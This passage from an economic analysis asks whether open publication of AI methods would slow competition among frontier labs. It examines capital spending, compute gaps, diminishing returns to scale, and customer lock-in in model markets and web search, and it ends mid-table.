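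The figures for different years come from counts that treat some spending differently. For the first nine months of 2026, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, an article on the Turkish financial site Hisse.net, gives $496.7 billion instead of $515 billion. It also reports that the companies' businesses generated $498 billion in cash over the same period. A year earlier, they had generated $144 billion more than they invested. Alphabet and Meta have not bought back any shares in 2026, after spending more than $66 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2025.

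Capital spending is an imperfect measure of how hard companies are racing. It includes data centers for ordinary cloud customers and, at Amazon, warehouses. It also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which have led Epoch's index for most of its history and rent much of their computing power from larger companies.

### Why spending may have kept rising

The simplest explanation is that R1 had no effect on racing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that capital spending by the largest data-center operators had quadrupled since GPT-4's release, in line with Epoch's earlier projection. A large cutback after January 2025 would have pushed spending below that projection, but a smaller one could have gone unnoticed if something else raised spending at the same time.

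Cheaper AI may have pushed spending up. Suppose a new method cuts the computing power needed for each answer to a tenth. Total demand for computing power then rises by half if people ask for 15 times as many answers, but falls by half if they ask for only five times as many. By mid-2026, demand was clearly strong. Epoch estimated that customers' demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Investor.bg's *Целта на Alphabet за разходи за 205 млрд. долара подхрани опасенията*, a Bulgarian article based on Reuters reporting, reports that Google's cloud revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 82 percent higher than a year earlier. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, justified a larger budget by saying that demand still exceeded the company's investments.

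This evidence supports a link between demand and spending, but not between R1 and demand. Cloutier and colleagues claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They are probably exaggerating, but if they are roughly right, R1 itself added little to the demand for data centers. Its published method could still have helped other developers make better or cheaper models that people did use.

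Customer demand also can't explain all the spending. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts on the same call that Google was devoting a significant part of its computing power to training Gemini 4, and that he was confident the model would be at the forefront of the next generation. Demand explains Meta's spending less well, because Meta had no cloud business when it raised its 2026 budget to as much as $145 billion in April. Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* reported that Mark Zuckerberg admitted Meta had no "very precise plan" for how each AI product would grow. In the same article, Lee Sustar, an analyst at Forrester, attributed the companies' bets to the seemingly high payoff of AI leadership. Meta also uses AI in its advertising and social networks, so it may have expected returns that did not depend on beating its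 rivals.

Spending might have grown even faster without R1. This can't be ruled out from the totals, but there was limited room for faster growth. By 2026 the four companies were investing almost all the cash their businesses produced. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers had delivered capacity late. Shortages like this also make it hard to infer motives from spending. If a company wants 120 units of computing power but can get only 100, it will still buy 100 after its wish to race weakens and it wants only 105.

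The remaining explanation, that DeepSeek disclosed too little to test the argument, has better support. Rivals had to work out missing details, and DeepSeek was not the leader. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not start publishing their own recipes, so they could still hope to keep their next advance to themselves. R1 gave them no reason to expect the immediate sharing in Gan's model or the shared benefits in Bostrom's argument. The episode is good evidence that one release by a close follower does not noticeably slow a race, but weak evidence about what would happen if all the leaders kept sharing their methods.

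Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on July 16, 2026, was a more demanding test than R1. Cloutier and colleagues consider it, unlike R1, capable of many of the programming tasks that earned Anthropic its revenue. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which summarizes an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, Kimi K3 cost about half as much to use as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The four companies did not cancel their spending plans in response. Alphabet raised its 2026 budget by $15 billion in July, and the four together spent 22 percent more in the third quarter than in the second. However, they had ordered much of that equipment long before, so their 2027 budgets will be better evidence.

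### A comparison that could separate the explanations

Total budgets can't show whether openness reduces racing, because openness could also raise demand. Suppose a company would have spent 40 on racing and 60 on serving customers. If openness cuts spending on racing to 30 and raises spending on serving customers to 90, the total rises from 100 to 120 even though the company races less.

Researchers would need to know how each company divides its computing power between developing new models and serving customers, and how it divides the development share among different capabilities. They could then compare a capability whose training method had become public, such as mathematical reasoning after R1, with one whose method had stayed secret. The explanations predict different results:

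| If openness... | Computing power for developing the open capability | Computing power for customers |
|---|---|---|
| had no effect | follows the same trend as for secret capabilities | follows its earlier trend |
| raised demand | may rise or stay the same | rises above its earlier trend |
| slowed a race that would have been faster | falls relative to secret capabilities | follows its earlier trend |
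| was too partial to matter | falls only after more complete disclosures | rises only if the partial disclosure cut costs |

Even a fall in spending on the open capability would not prove that development had slowed, as d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model showed. Researchers would also have to check whether companies waited longer between models or spent more time on safety testing.

Testing whether spending fell when methods spread would require looking at several releases, since other events can hide the effect of any single one. On January 21, 2025, the day after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centers over four years. They had prepared the plan before they could read DeepSeek's paper, but the spending that followed was recorded after R1's release.

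## Computing power as the advantage that remains

If everyone knew the same methods, critics of the openness argument say, the lab with the most computing power would win.

### What publication can equalize

How capable a model becomes depends largely on its effective compute. This is the physical computing power ("compute") that goes into training, multiplied by how efficiently the developer's methods use it:

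effective compute = efficiency of methods × physical compute

Publishing methods can remove a leader's advantage in efficiency, but not its advantage in chips. Suppose a leader's methods are 3 times as efficient as a follower's, and the leader has 5 times as many chips. The leader has 3 × 5 = 15 times the follower's effective compute. If it publishes everything and the follower can use all of it, the leader still has 5 times as much.

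How long a follower needs to close such a gap depends on how fast the field is moving. If both labs' effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the follower is 12 months behind before publication. Afterwards, the lag is

12 × ln(5)/ln(15) ≈ 7 months

Publication therefore removes about 40 percent of the lag. The assumed growth rate is close to that in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025), in which the largest developers' training compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency grows 2.8-fold, or 14-fold together. A general slowdown in AI would make a lead in chips last longer. If the growth rate were only 8-fold a year, the leader's extra chips would keep it ahead for about nine months instead of seven.

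### How unequal the labs are

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American labs were using at the end of 2025, in units of Nvidia H100 chips. The last column of the table, calculated with the formula above, shows how far each lab would trail OpenAI if all five shared their methods, differed only in chips and grew 15-fold a year.

| Lab | H100 equivalents (median) | 90% range | Months behind OpenAI from chips alone |
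|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | – |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 0.4 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 1.7 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2.5 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4.6 |

Sharing methods would make the race among these labs very close, which is what Bostrom feared. The totals include chips that serve customers, so a lab with a smaller total could use more chips for training than a rival with a larger one. Anthropic took first place on Epoch's capabilities index in June 2026, although Epoch estimates that it had only about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025.

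Developers outside this group face a much larger gap. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. But these companies do not use all of it to build leading models. Google rents out much of its compute or uses it for purposes unrelated to Google DeepMind, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the five labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

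The largest data centers show how expensive it has become to compete. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, at about 1,037 megawatts in November. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has about 946 and OpenAI's Abilene site 824, roughly the average electricity use of San Diego. Individual estimates can easily be off by a factor of 1.4, so the order is uncertain. Epoch AI also finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so no site holds the record for long.

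Countries also differ widely in computing power. Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China had 15 percent. Chinese developers can read an American paper immediately, but American export controls limit the chips they can buy, and Chinese-made chips are scarce. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia with the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, less than 5 percent of what OpenAI was using a year earlier.

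Huawei's output depends on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per unit of memory will grow from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold. Together, these projections imply that Nvidia would produce roughly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026 and still about 100 times as much in 2028.

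The example above also had a five-to-one advantage in chips, which produced a seven-month lag after full disclosure. Chinese models have also trailed American ones by an average of seven months, even though the leading American labs kept their methods secret. The match is probably partly luck, since national totals are a poor guide to what one lab can use. But if the ratio is about right for individual labs, Chinese developers already had methods roughly as good as the Americans', and publication would have shortened their lag very little.

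### How much progress comes from methods

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effects of methods and scale. They compared the scores of 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test. They estimated each model's training compute from its size and the amount of its training text. They used a regression to divide the differences in scores among compute, improvements that every developer shared over time, lasting advantages of particular developers, and a remainder specific to each model.

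For the best models, compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance. The compute behind the top model grew about 5,000-fold during the period, while shared improvements in method were equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Methods mattered much more for small models, where some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same score.

The 80 to 90 percent figure is scale's share of progress over time, so publication could remove more than 10 to 20 percent of a leader's advantage over its current rivals. The 5,000-fold increase separates the best model of 2023 from the best of early 2025, and two current rivals are much closer than that. If one lab has 10 percent more chips than another but its methods are twice as efficient, nearly all its advantage comes from methods. Methods could therefore explain much of the difference between OpenAI and Google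 DeepMind.

Estimates of how fast methods improve also vary widely. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, mostly at MIT, tried to explain an earlier finding that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern components from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. Together these components improved efficiency less than 10-fold, and other innovations from the literature added a further factor of less than 10.

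Most of the missing gains seemed to depend on scale. The researchers trained models of different sizes and found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at a low level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, this advantage grew to 352-fold.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent figure, a 700-fold fall since 2019 in the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model. The yearly rates in the table are calculated by spreading each total evenly over its period.

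| What the estimate measures | Period | Gain in efficiency | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical language models | 2012–2023 | 22,000-fold | 2.5-fold |
| MIT experiments, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2012–2023 | 3,360-fold | 2.1-fold |
| MIT experiments, small budgets | 2012–2023 | about 20-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Training time to match GPT-2 | 2019–2026 | 700-fold | 2.5-fold |

If a method works better at larger scale, publishing it helps developers with more computing power the most. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017 for anyone to use, but by this account developers with large budgets gained far more from it than small ones did. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the leader's methods triple efficiency at its own scale but only double it for a follower with a fifth of the chips. After full disclosure, the leader has (5 × 3)/(1 × 2) =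 7.5 times the follower's effective computing power instead of 5 times, and the follower is about nine months behind instead of seven.

The evidence for this effect comes from very small models, the largest with 29 million parameters. The 352-fold figure is therefore a long extrapolation, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that it is sensitive to small errors in how they measured the LSTM's improvement with scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had allowed for changes of this kind in a statistical analysis of historical models and found them negligible. Neither study covers the reasoning methods that developers have introduced since.

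### Copies and longer reasoning

Chips remain useful after training. If two labs have the same model, the one with five times as many chips for running it can serve five times as many customers or assign five times as many copies to a job. A lab would keep this advantage even if it released its finished model. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to run products for around a billion people.

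The value of extra copies depends on the work. A thousand copies can search different parts of a large program for security flaws at the same time, but they may be little better than ten at planning a single experiment. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* leaves open how the economic returns from running more tasks would differ between large and small developers.

Developers can also use more compute on a single problem, by letting a model reason for longer or try repeatedly. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20 percent of its attempts, and a program can check the answers. A small lab that can run one attempt has a 20 percent chance of success, while a larger lab that can run five has a 67 percent chance. If both labs then get five times as many chips, their chances rise to 67 and 99.6 percent. The larger lab's advantage shrinks because neither lab can exceed 100 percent. In practice, tests mix easy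 problems with very hard ones, so scores rise more gradually.

### Whether a lead in compute can compound

Labs also use compute to run AI systems that do AI research. Cunningham and colleagues model this as a loop, in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps to find better algorithms. They ask when the loop would keep speeding up progress even if a lab stopped adding researchers and chips. In their basic model, it would if

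a + (b × c) > 1

where *a* is the percentage by which discovery speeds up when existing algorithms improve by 1 percent, *b* is the percentage by which it speeds up when AI capability rises by 1 percent, and *c* is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithms improve by 1 percent. In most industries *a* is well below 1, because ideas get harder to find.

With invented values of 0.4 for *a*, 0.8 for *b* and 0.5 for *c*, the total is 0.8, and progress would gradually slow without more chips or people. If AI became twice as useful for research, *b* would be 1.6, the total would be 1.2, and progress would accelerate.

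Cunningham and colleagues calculate from the available data that self-sustaining acceleration would require AI research to become 15 percent more productive for every extra point on Epoch's capabilities index. They roughly estimate that the actual gain has been 9 percent since the arrival of coding agents, AI systems that write and test software on their own, and they see signs that it is rising. The 9 percent comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, so it is weak evidence of how far away the threshold is.

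Faster AI research does not by itself widen one lab's lead. If labs published every discovery immediately, automated research at the leading lab would improve every lab's efficiency equally. A lab with five times as many chips as a rival would stay five times ahead in effective compute, whether methods improved 3-fold or 30-fold a year.

A delay in publication changes this. Suppose the leader publishes three months late and the follower uses each method as soon as it appears. In the table, as before, both labs' physical compute grows 5-fold a year and the leader has five times as many chips.

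| Yearly improvement in methods | Leader's efficiency advantage from the delay | Total lead in effective compute | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.3 | 6.6 | 8.3 months |
| 30-fold | 2.3 | 11.7 | 5.9 months |

When research is faster, the same delay represents much more progress. The leader's systems are further ahead of the follower's, even though the follower is fewer months behind. If research became largely automated, a short lag would therefore be poor evidence that the prizes for first and second place are close in value.

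A lead could also compound through revenue. In an extended version of the model, more capable AI raises economic output, which pays for more chips. A lab that earned more because it had more compute could then buy a larger share of the next generation of chips, even if every method were public. According to Epoch's figures, Anthropic and OpenAI together had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20 percent and grow a third faster than the world total, they will have about 80 percent within five years.

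Research automation might not go that far. AI systems might remain poor at choosing which problems to study, so that human researchers limit the pace. They might get better at optimizing algorithms without becoming much more useful for other work. High-quality data could run short, and labs may need large experiments to find out whether an idea works.

If AI research needs large experiments, runaway progress would be less likely, but chips would matter more in a race. A lab that could run five times as many experiments as its rivals would probably make more of the discoveries. The rivals would benefit from those discoveries only while the lab kept publishing them.

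### Diminishing returns to scale

The most developed reply to the objection is that extra compute eventually buys little. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one that starts at the same budget and spends about 3.6 times as much each year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware and better methods. They measure performance by loss, a number that falls as a model gets better at predicting text. In their formula,

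loss = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

where *C* is effective compute. Doubling effective compute removes about 10 percent of the loss above 1.7, so each doubling gains less than the one before. The gap between the two developers grows for about three years and then shrinks, even though the gap in spending keeps growing.

This result depends on sharing methods. The last column of the table below shows a modified version of their model, in which the small developer gets cheaper hardware but no new methods.

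| Years since equal budgets | Large budget ÷ small budget | Gap in loss, methods shared | Gap in loss, no new methods for the small developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 45 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 580 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 336,000 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

After ten years, the gap is more than five times as large if the small developer gets no new methods. Diminishing returns therefore make open methods more valuable to small developers, because a modest budget is enough to get close to the best models with current methods.

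Data on actual models only partly support this argument. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson found that models in a fixed price range had been closing in on the best ones, but that the gap between models of a fixed size and the best was constant or growing. They are also unsure whether their formula applies to models that learn from their own attempts at a task, as reasoning models now do, because such models are not limited to imitating human text.

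A small gap in loss can also accompany a large gap in what models can do. *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, by the same MIT group, shows that the gap between models closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score, but can persist or grow on measures without one, such as the length of task a model can complete. Suppose a task succeeds only if every step does, and a large developer's model makes half as many errors per step as a small developer's. The large developer's model can then complete tasks about twice as long at the same success rate.

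| Errors per step, large and small developer | Success on a 10-step task | Steps in a task that succeeds half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% and 1% | 95.1% and 90.4% | 138 and 69 |
| 0.05% and 0.1% | 99.5% and 99.0% | 1,386 and 693 |

On the short task, the larger developer's advantage falls from nearly five percentage points to half a point, but the difference in task length grows from 69 steps to 693. Customers who need short, routine answers will soon have little reason to pay the larger developer more, while those who want AI to run long projects may still pay a lot.

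In some races, only rank matters. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, but in a tournament between chess programs, the stronger one still wins the prize. If labs are competing for one contract or for military superiority, a small remaining advantage in compute may decide the outcome.

### Cheaper methods and rented chips

Small developers don't have to match the leader's budget to reach a level the leader passed earlier. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold with small developers included. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes a model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, that performs about as well as Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. The report attributes this to careful selection and cleaning of the model's training data.

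These gains make it harder for the leader to keep any capability it already has to itself, and publication would speed them up. But they don't put the small developer ahead, because the leader can apply the same methods to far more chips. The best models had also already passed the score used in the 50-fold comparison in January 2023.

Companies can also rent chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, from its competitor SpaceXAI. The agreement also covers part of Colossus 2 and costs up to $15 billion a year. So a lab that can raise the money can get the chips it lacks from a rival that would rather have the income.

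Renting moves chips between labs but does not quickly increase the supply. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of an AI chip rose by about 30 percent in 2026 as demand exceeded supply, and names Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely causes. A university or small company that has just learned a leading lab's methods must bid against that lab for the chips needed to use those methods.

### A race for chips and power

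The evidence suggests that openness alone would shift much of the race to chips and power rather than end it. Mertens and colleagues think the importance of compute helps to explain why companies are already racing to build data centers. Publication would make compute a larger part of the difference between those companies. But for work where cheap models are good enough, open methods and diminishing returns would together leave the winner with little to gain, so labs would have less reason to outspend each other on chips.

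A race for chips may still be less dangerous than a race for ideas. A lab that skips a month of safety testing can release a model a month earlier, but it can't get a power plant or a chip factory built any sooner. Large data centers take years to build, and outsiders can follow their progress. Epoch AI, for example, estimates their capacity partly from satellite images and building permits. If chips decided who won, a lab could pause for a month of tests without falling far behind, as long as it kept building.

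A lab that delays a product for safety testing could still lose revenue, which it needs to pay for chips. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and in April it agreed to large expansions of its computing capacity with Amazon and Google. A lab that paused during such a quarter would have less to spend on its next data center, even if all its rivals shared their methods.

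## Customers, distribution and usage data

Suppose two labs know the same methods and own the same number of chips, but one released its product a year before the other. If the first lab's customers leave as soon as a rival offers something better or cheaper, the head start is worth about a year of extra sales. If they stay, the first lab can earn more than the second for a long time without having the better product.

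### Why customers might stay

The simplest reason customers stay with an early supplier is that switching takes work. A company that has tuned its written instructions to one model has to rewrite and test them before it can use another. If it has also connected the model to its documents, software and approval procedures, changing suppliers can disrupt work that has little to do with AI.

An assistant that is the default on a phone or browser can keep customers even when switching is free, because many people never look for another. Brand and trust help established suppliers when buyers can't easily judge quality or when they fear blame for a bad choice. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, quote the old saying that "no one ever got fired for buying IBM".

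A data flywheel keeps customers by using their data to make the product better. Publishing a training method that needs less data might weaken that advantage, but it would not change a default setting or a brand.

### How often business customers change models

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied companies that pay to use language models in their own software. Their main data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through a single connection, and they also used records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. They measured use in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

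The lead on OpenRouter changed often in 2025, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of traffic at some point. The ten most popular models at the end of the year together had 20 percent of the traffic four months earlier, and none of them existed ten months earlier.

Individual companies looked more settled. The share that used more than one model in a given month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to about 50 percent in mid-2025, but most of these companies still relied on a single model for more than 90 percent of their use. Demirer and colleagues think these companies were mostly experimenting. A company that tests alternatives but relies on one model at a time may be ready to switch, or may have found that switching isn't worth the trouble.

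Small price differences did not cause large shifts in sales. When a seller cut its price by 10 percent, its sales volume rose by slightly more than 10 percent, so its revenue barely changed. The estimate compares sellers of the same model, but these sellers also differ in speed and reliability, so customers have reasons not to choose the cheapest one. The estimate also covers only short-term reactions, and Demirer and colleagues could not fully rule out that sellers changed their prices in response to demand.

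New models mostly did not take customers from other developers. When Anthropic released a new Sonnet model, most of its use came from earlier Sonnet models. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* reports the same general pattern, based on the same research.

A company can therefore keep all its customers and still lose its lead. Suppose the leader has 60 percent of a market that then grows to four times its size. If it keeps all its business but wins only 20 percent of the new business, its share falls to 30 percent. Frequent changes of leader in a growing market are weak evidence against lock-in. Lock-in could become more valuable once growth slows and there are fewer new customers to win.

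Sales have become less concentrated. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, calculates that a standard index of concentration fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years. The index is the sum of the squares of sellers' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal sellers score 2,000. Du also finds that prices began to fall faster in May 2024 and attributes this to competition.

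Turnover is probably faster on OpenRouter than elsewhere, because the service makes switching easy, its customers are mostly young software companies, and programming accounts for nearly half of its recent traffic. Nagle and Yue estimate that it handles about 1 percent of the market or less.

### Why buyers pay more for closed models

Buyers of AI models appear to care about more than price and measured quality. Nagle and Yue examined daily use and prices on OpenRouter from May to September 2025, along with scores on several benchmarks. Open-weight models cost about one-sixth as much as closed ones and scored about 90 percent as high on a test of graduate-level science, but they accounted for only 21 percent of the tokens and 4 percent of the revenue.

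Some popular closed models scored lower and cost more than an open-weight alternative. Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the science test, 75 percent to 67, and on a programming test, 52 percent to 46. Qwen cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1, but customers used GPT-4.1 far more. In most of Nagle and Yue's statistical comparisons, customers used open-weight models 63 to 88 percent less than closed models with similar prices and scores.

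They also calculated that spending would fall by about 71 percent, or roughly $25 billion across the whole market in 2025, if customers switched whenever an open-weight model was both better and cheaper. The dollar figure is very uncertain because it assumes that OpenRouter's customers are typical.

Nagle and Yue list many possible reasons for the preference but do not test them. These include switching costs, legal protection offered by established suppliers, fear of Chinese models and ignorance of what is available. Public benchmarks may also overstate how useful open-weight models are, since these models do relatively worse on private tests. Customers could have made some of the savings by moving to a newer, cheaper closed model, which suggests that many had not kept up with new releases.

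These customers may have since changed their minds. In the blog post *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, the investor Tunguz reports that open-weight models handled 69.1 percent of the OpenRouter tokens he could classify as open or closed. If open-weight models still cost about one-sixth as much, closed models would earn nearly three-quarters of the revenue while handling only 30.9 percent of the tokens, so a leader can keep most of the revenue even after losing most of the traffic.

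The high price of closed models supports the critics of the openness argument, because it means a near match in capability does not eliminate the leaders' profits. But it is weak evidence of a first-mover advantage, because buyers may be paying for reliability, reputation or legal protection, which a company that arrived late could also offer.

### Anthropic's rise

OpenAI led early in selling models to software developers. It offered them GPT-3.5 in March 2023, and its models were the most capable available for about the next year. If early customers had been locked in and made up most of the later market, OpenAI should still have been well ahead in 2025.

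Customers on OpenRouter spent $2.7 million on Anthropic's models, $831,000 on Google's and $359,000 on OpenAI's in the week of September 14, 2025, according to Nagle and Yue's calculations. Anthropic's total was about seven and a half times OpenAI's. OpenRouter's data excludes the many customers who buy directly from OpenAI, so the ratio does not apply to the whole market.

Estimates of total revenue also show how quickly a later entrant could grow. Nagle and Yue use an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI was earning $12 billion a year in July 2025. In 2026, SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion. These are outside estimates from different dates, so they do not show which company is larger now. In Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, the analyst Azeem Azhar estimates that customers outside China spent $110 billion on generative AI in the year to June 2026. Dividing Anthropic's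 figure by this one would not give its market share, because annualized revenue projects a recent rate of sales over a full year, while Azhar's figure is a total of actual spending.

Anthropic's success is good evidence that arriving first did not secure the business market. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI's existing customers were free to leave, since many of Anthropic's customers may have been new to AI or may have used both companies. It also shows little about consumers. In the estimates Nagle and Yue use, only about 20 percent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue came from selling model access to software developers. Its own products, mainly ChatGPT, reached around a billion people that year, so OpenAI could lose market share among developers and keep a large lead elsewhere.

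A shortage of computing power may also help later entrants. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, notes that limited capacity could stop any one supplier from capturing the whole market. A leader that cannot serve everyone who wants its product leaves some customers to its rivals, even those who would have been loyal.

### Defaults, habit and data in web search

In web search, an older market, Google has kept a large lead over a capable rival. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment to find out why. The researchers recruited 2,354 Americans who used desktop computers and recorded their searches with a browser extension. Before the experiment, 96 percent of the participants used Google for most of their searches.

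The researchers randomly assigned participants to a control group or one of three treatments. The table shows the main results for people who had been using Google.

| Treatment | What happened |
|---|---|
| Choose a default search engine, with help to set it up | 1.2% switched to Bing |
| $10 to use Bing for two weeks, then a free choice | 58% switched; 33% of those chose to keep Bing |
| $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then no further instructions or payments | 81% accepted; Bing's share among those who switched was 46% two months later |

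Almost nobody left Google when they were only required to choose a search engine. But about 19 percent of the people offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks ended up choosing it (33 percent of 58 percent). Many said that Bing was better than they had expected and that they had got used to it. Google therefore benefits more from people's unfamiliarity with Bing than from any difficulty in switching.

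Inattention also kept some people in the third treatment on Bing. Among those who still used it at the end, 38 percent preferred it, while 42 percent had forgotten to switch back or had not bothered. Allcott and colleagues estimate that switching costs are negligible but that about a third of users are persistently inattentive to which search engine they have.

To test how much quality matters, the researchers reversed the order of Bing's results for some participants. These participants noticed the results were worse, but Bing's share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points, an effect too small to distinguish from chance. The true effect could have been as large as 9 points.

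The researchers then used a market model to predict how several policies would change Bing's share of American desktop searches, which starts at 11 percent.

| Change | Predicted effect on Bing's share |
|---|---|
| Chrome users choose a search engine when they install the browser | +1.3 points |
| No inattention, switching costs or mistaken beliefs about quality | +13 points |
| Bing is the default at first, and users choose later | about +15 points |
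| Bing is the default in every browser | +39 points |
| Google gives Bing its data on searches and clicks | little change |

Even without inattention, switching costs or mistaken beliefs, Google would keep about three-quarters of the market because most people prefer it. Changing defaults can move far more people than removing those obstacles would, but many would then be using a search engine they like less.

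The result for data depends on strong assumptions about Bing's internal records, and Allcott and colleagues call it more speculative than their other findings. Microsoft supplied the records. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth had consulted for Google in litigation.

People who have used only ChatGPT may underestimate its rivals, just as Google users underestimated Bing. If so, OpenAI's early start with consumers could be worth more than its early start with software developers, who compare models regularly. But the search experiment did not include chatbots, and people might notice differences between chatbots more easily than differences between lists of links.

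### When usage data gives a lasting edge

Whether usage data protects a leader depends partly on which customers benefit from it. The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright (2023), who model competition between companies that learn from their customers, distinguish two cases. In learning across users, one customer's data improves the product for everyone, as in the usual picture of a data flywheel. In learning within a user, the data improves the product only for the person or business that supplied it, which makes existing customers less likely to leave but does not help to win new ones.

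Learning across users keeps a company ahead only if more data still improves the product after a rival has plenty, customers care about the improvement, and rivals can't get equally useful data elsewhere. In the search experiment, the first two effects were weak. Allcott and colleagues estimated from Bing's records that giving Bing access to Google's data would raise the share of results that users click from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. Few people switched when Bing's quality changed by much more than that.

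They also found that the benefit of data was roughly logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the data improved quality by about the same amount. With such returns, the leader's advantage depends on the ratio of its data to its rival's. A company with ten times as much data as its rival has the same advantage in quality whether the two have served ten million and one million searches or ten billion and one billion. The lead grows only if the ratio grows, and a latecomer with more users would eventually take the lead.

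Other companies matched OpenAI's models within a few months despite its huge number of users, so data from ordinary conversations has not given it a decisive edge in general ability. Records of long, difficult jobs could be more valuable. A company whose coding assistant works inside thousands of businesses can see which changes programmers accept or reject, and a rival can't get that information from public text. How quickly rivals have caught up on general benchmarks would not reveal this kind of advantage.

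### When the customer learns to use one model

Customers who build applications on a particular model also learn where it fails and how to get good results from it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) examines how this experience affects competition. It assumes that the competing models start out equally capable, so its analysis is useful for a world in which everyone knows the same methods.

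Their model has two periods:

1. An established developer, the incumbent, sets a high or low fee for its model and decides how open to make it. Openness here means anything that makes the model easier to adapt, including downloadable weights, documentation, software tools and permissive licenses.
2. A customer, called the deployer, decides how much to invest in building an application. More investment leads to more use, which gives the deployer more experience with that model.
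3. A rival with a low fee enters in the second period. The deployer's experience makes it cheaper to stay with the incumbent. But the incumbent's earlier openness makes it cheaper to leave, because some of the published tools and technical information also help the deployer adapt the rival's model.

When both developers offer the same second-period terms, the deployer stays if

k × Q ≥ η

where *Q* is use in the first period, *k* is how much the deployer learns from each unit of use, and η is the incumbent's openness in that period.

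The incumbent then has three possible strategies. Under Harvest, it charges a high fee, opens its model fully and accepts that the deployer will leave in the second period. Under Defend, it keeps the high fee but limits openness enough to stop the deployer from leaving. Under Dominate, it charges a low fee so that the deployer uses the model heavily and gains a lot of experience. The incumbent can then be fairly open without losing the deployer.

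The table applies Xu and colleagues' formulas to the values in one of their illustrations, in which the deployer earns 5 per unit of use and openness can't exceed 1.5.

| Strength of learning (*k*) | Strategy | First fee | First-period openness | Use, first period | Use, second period | Incumbent's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
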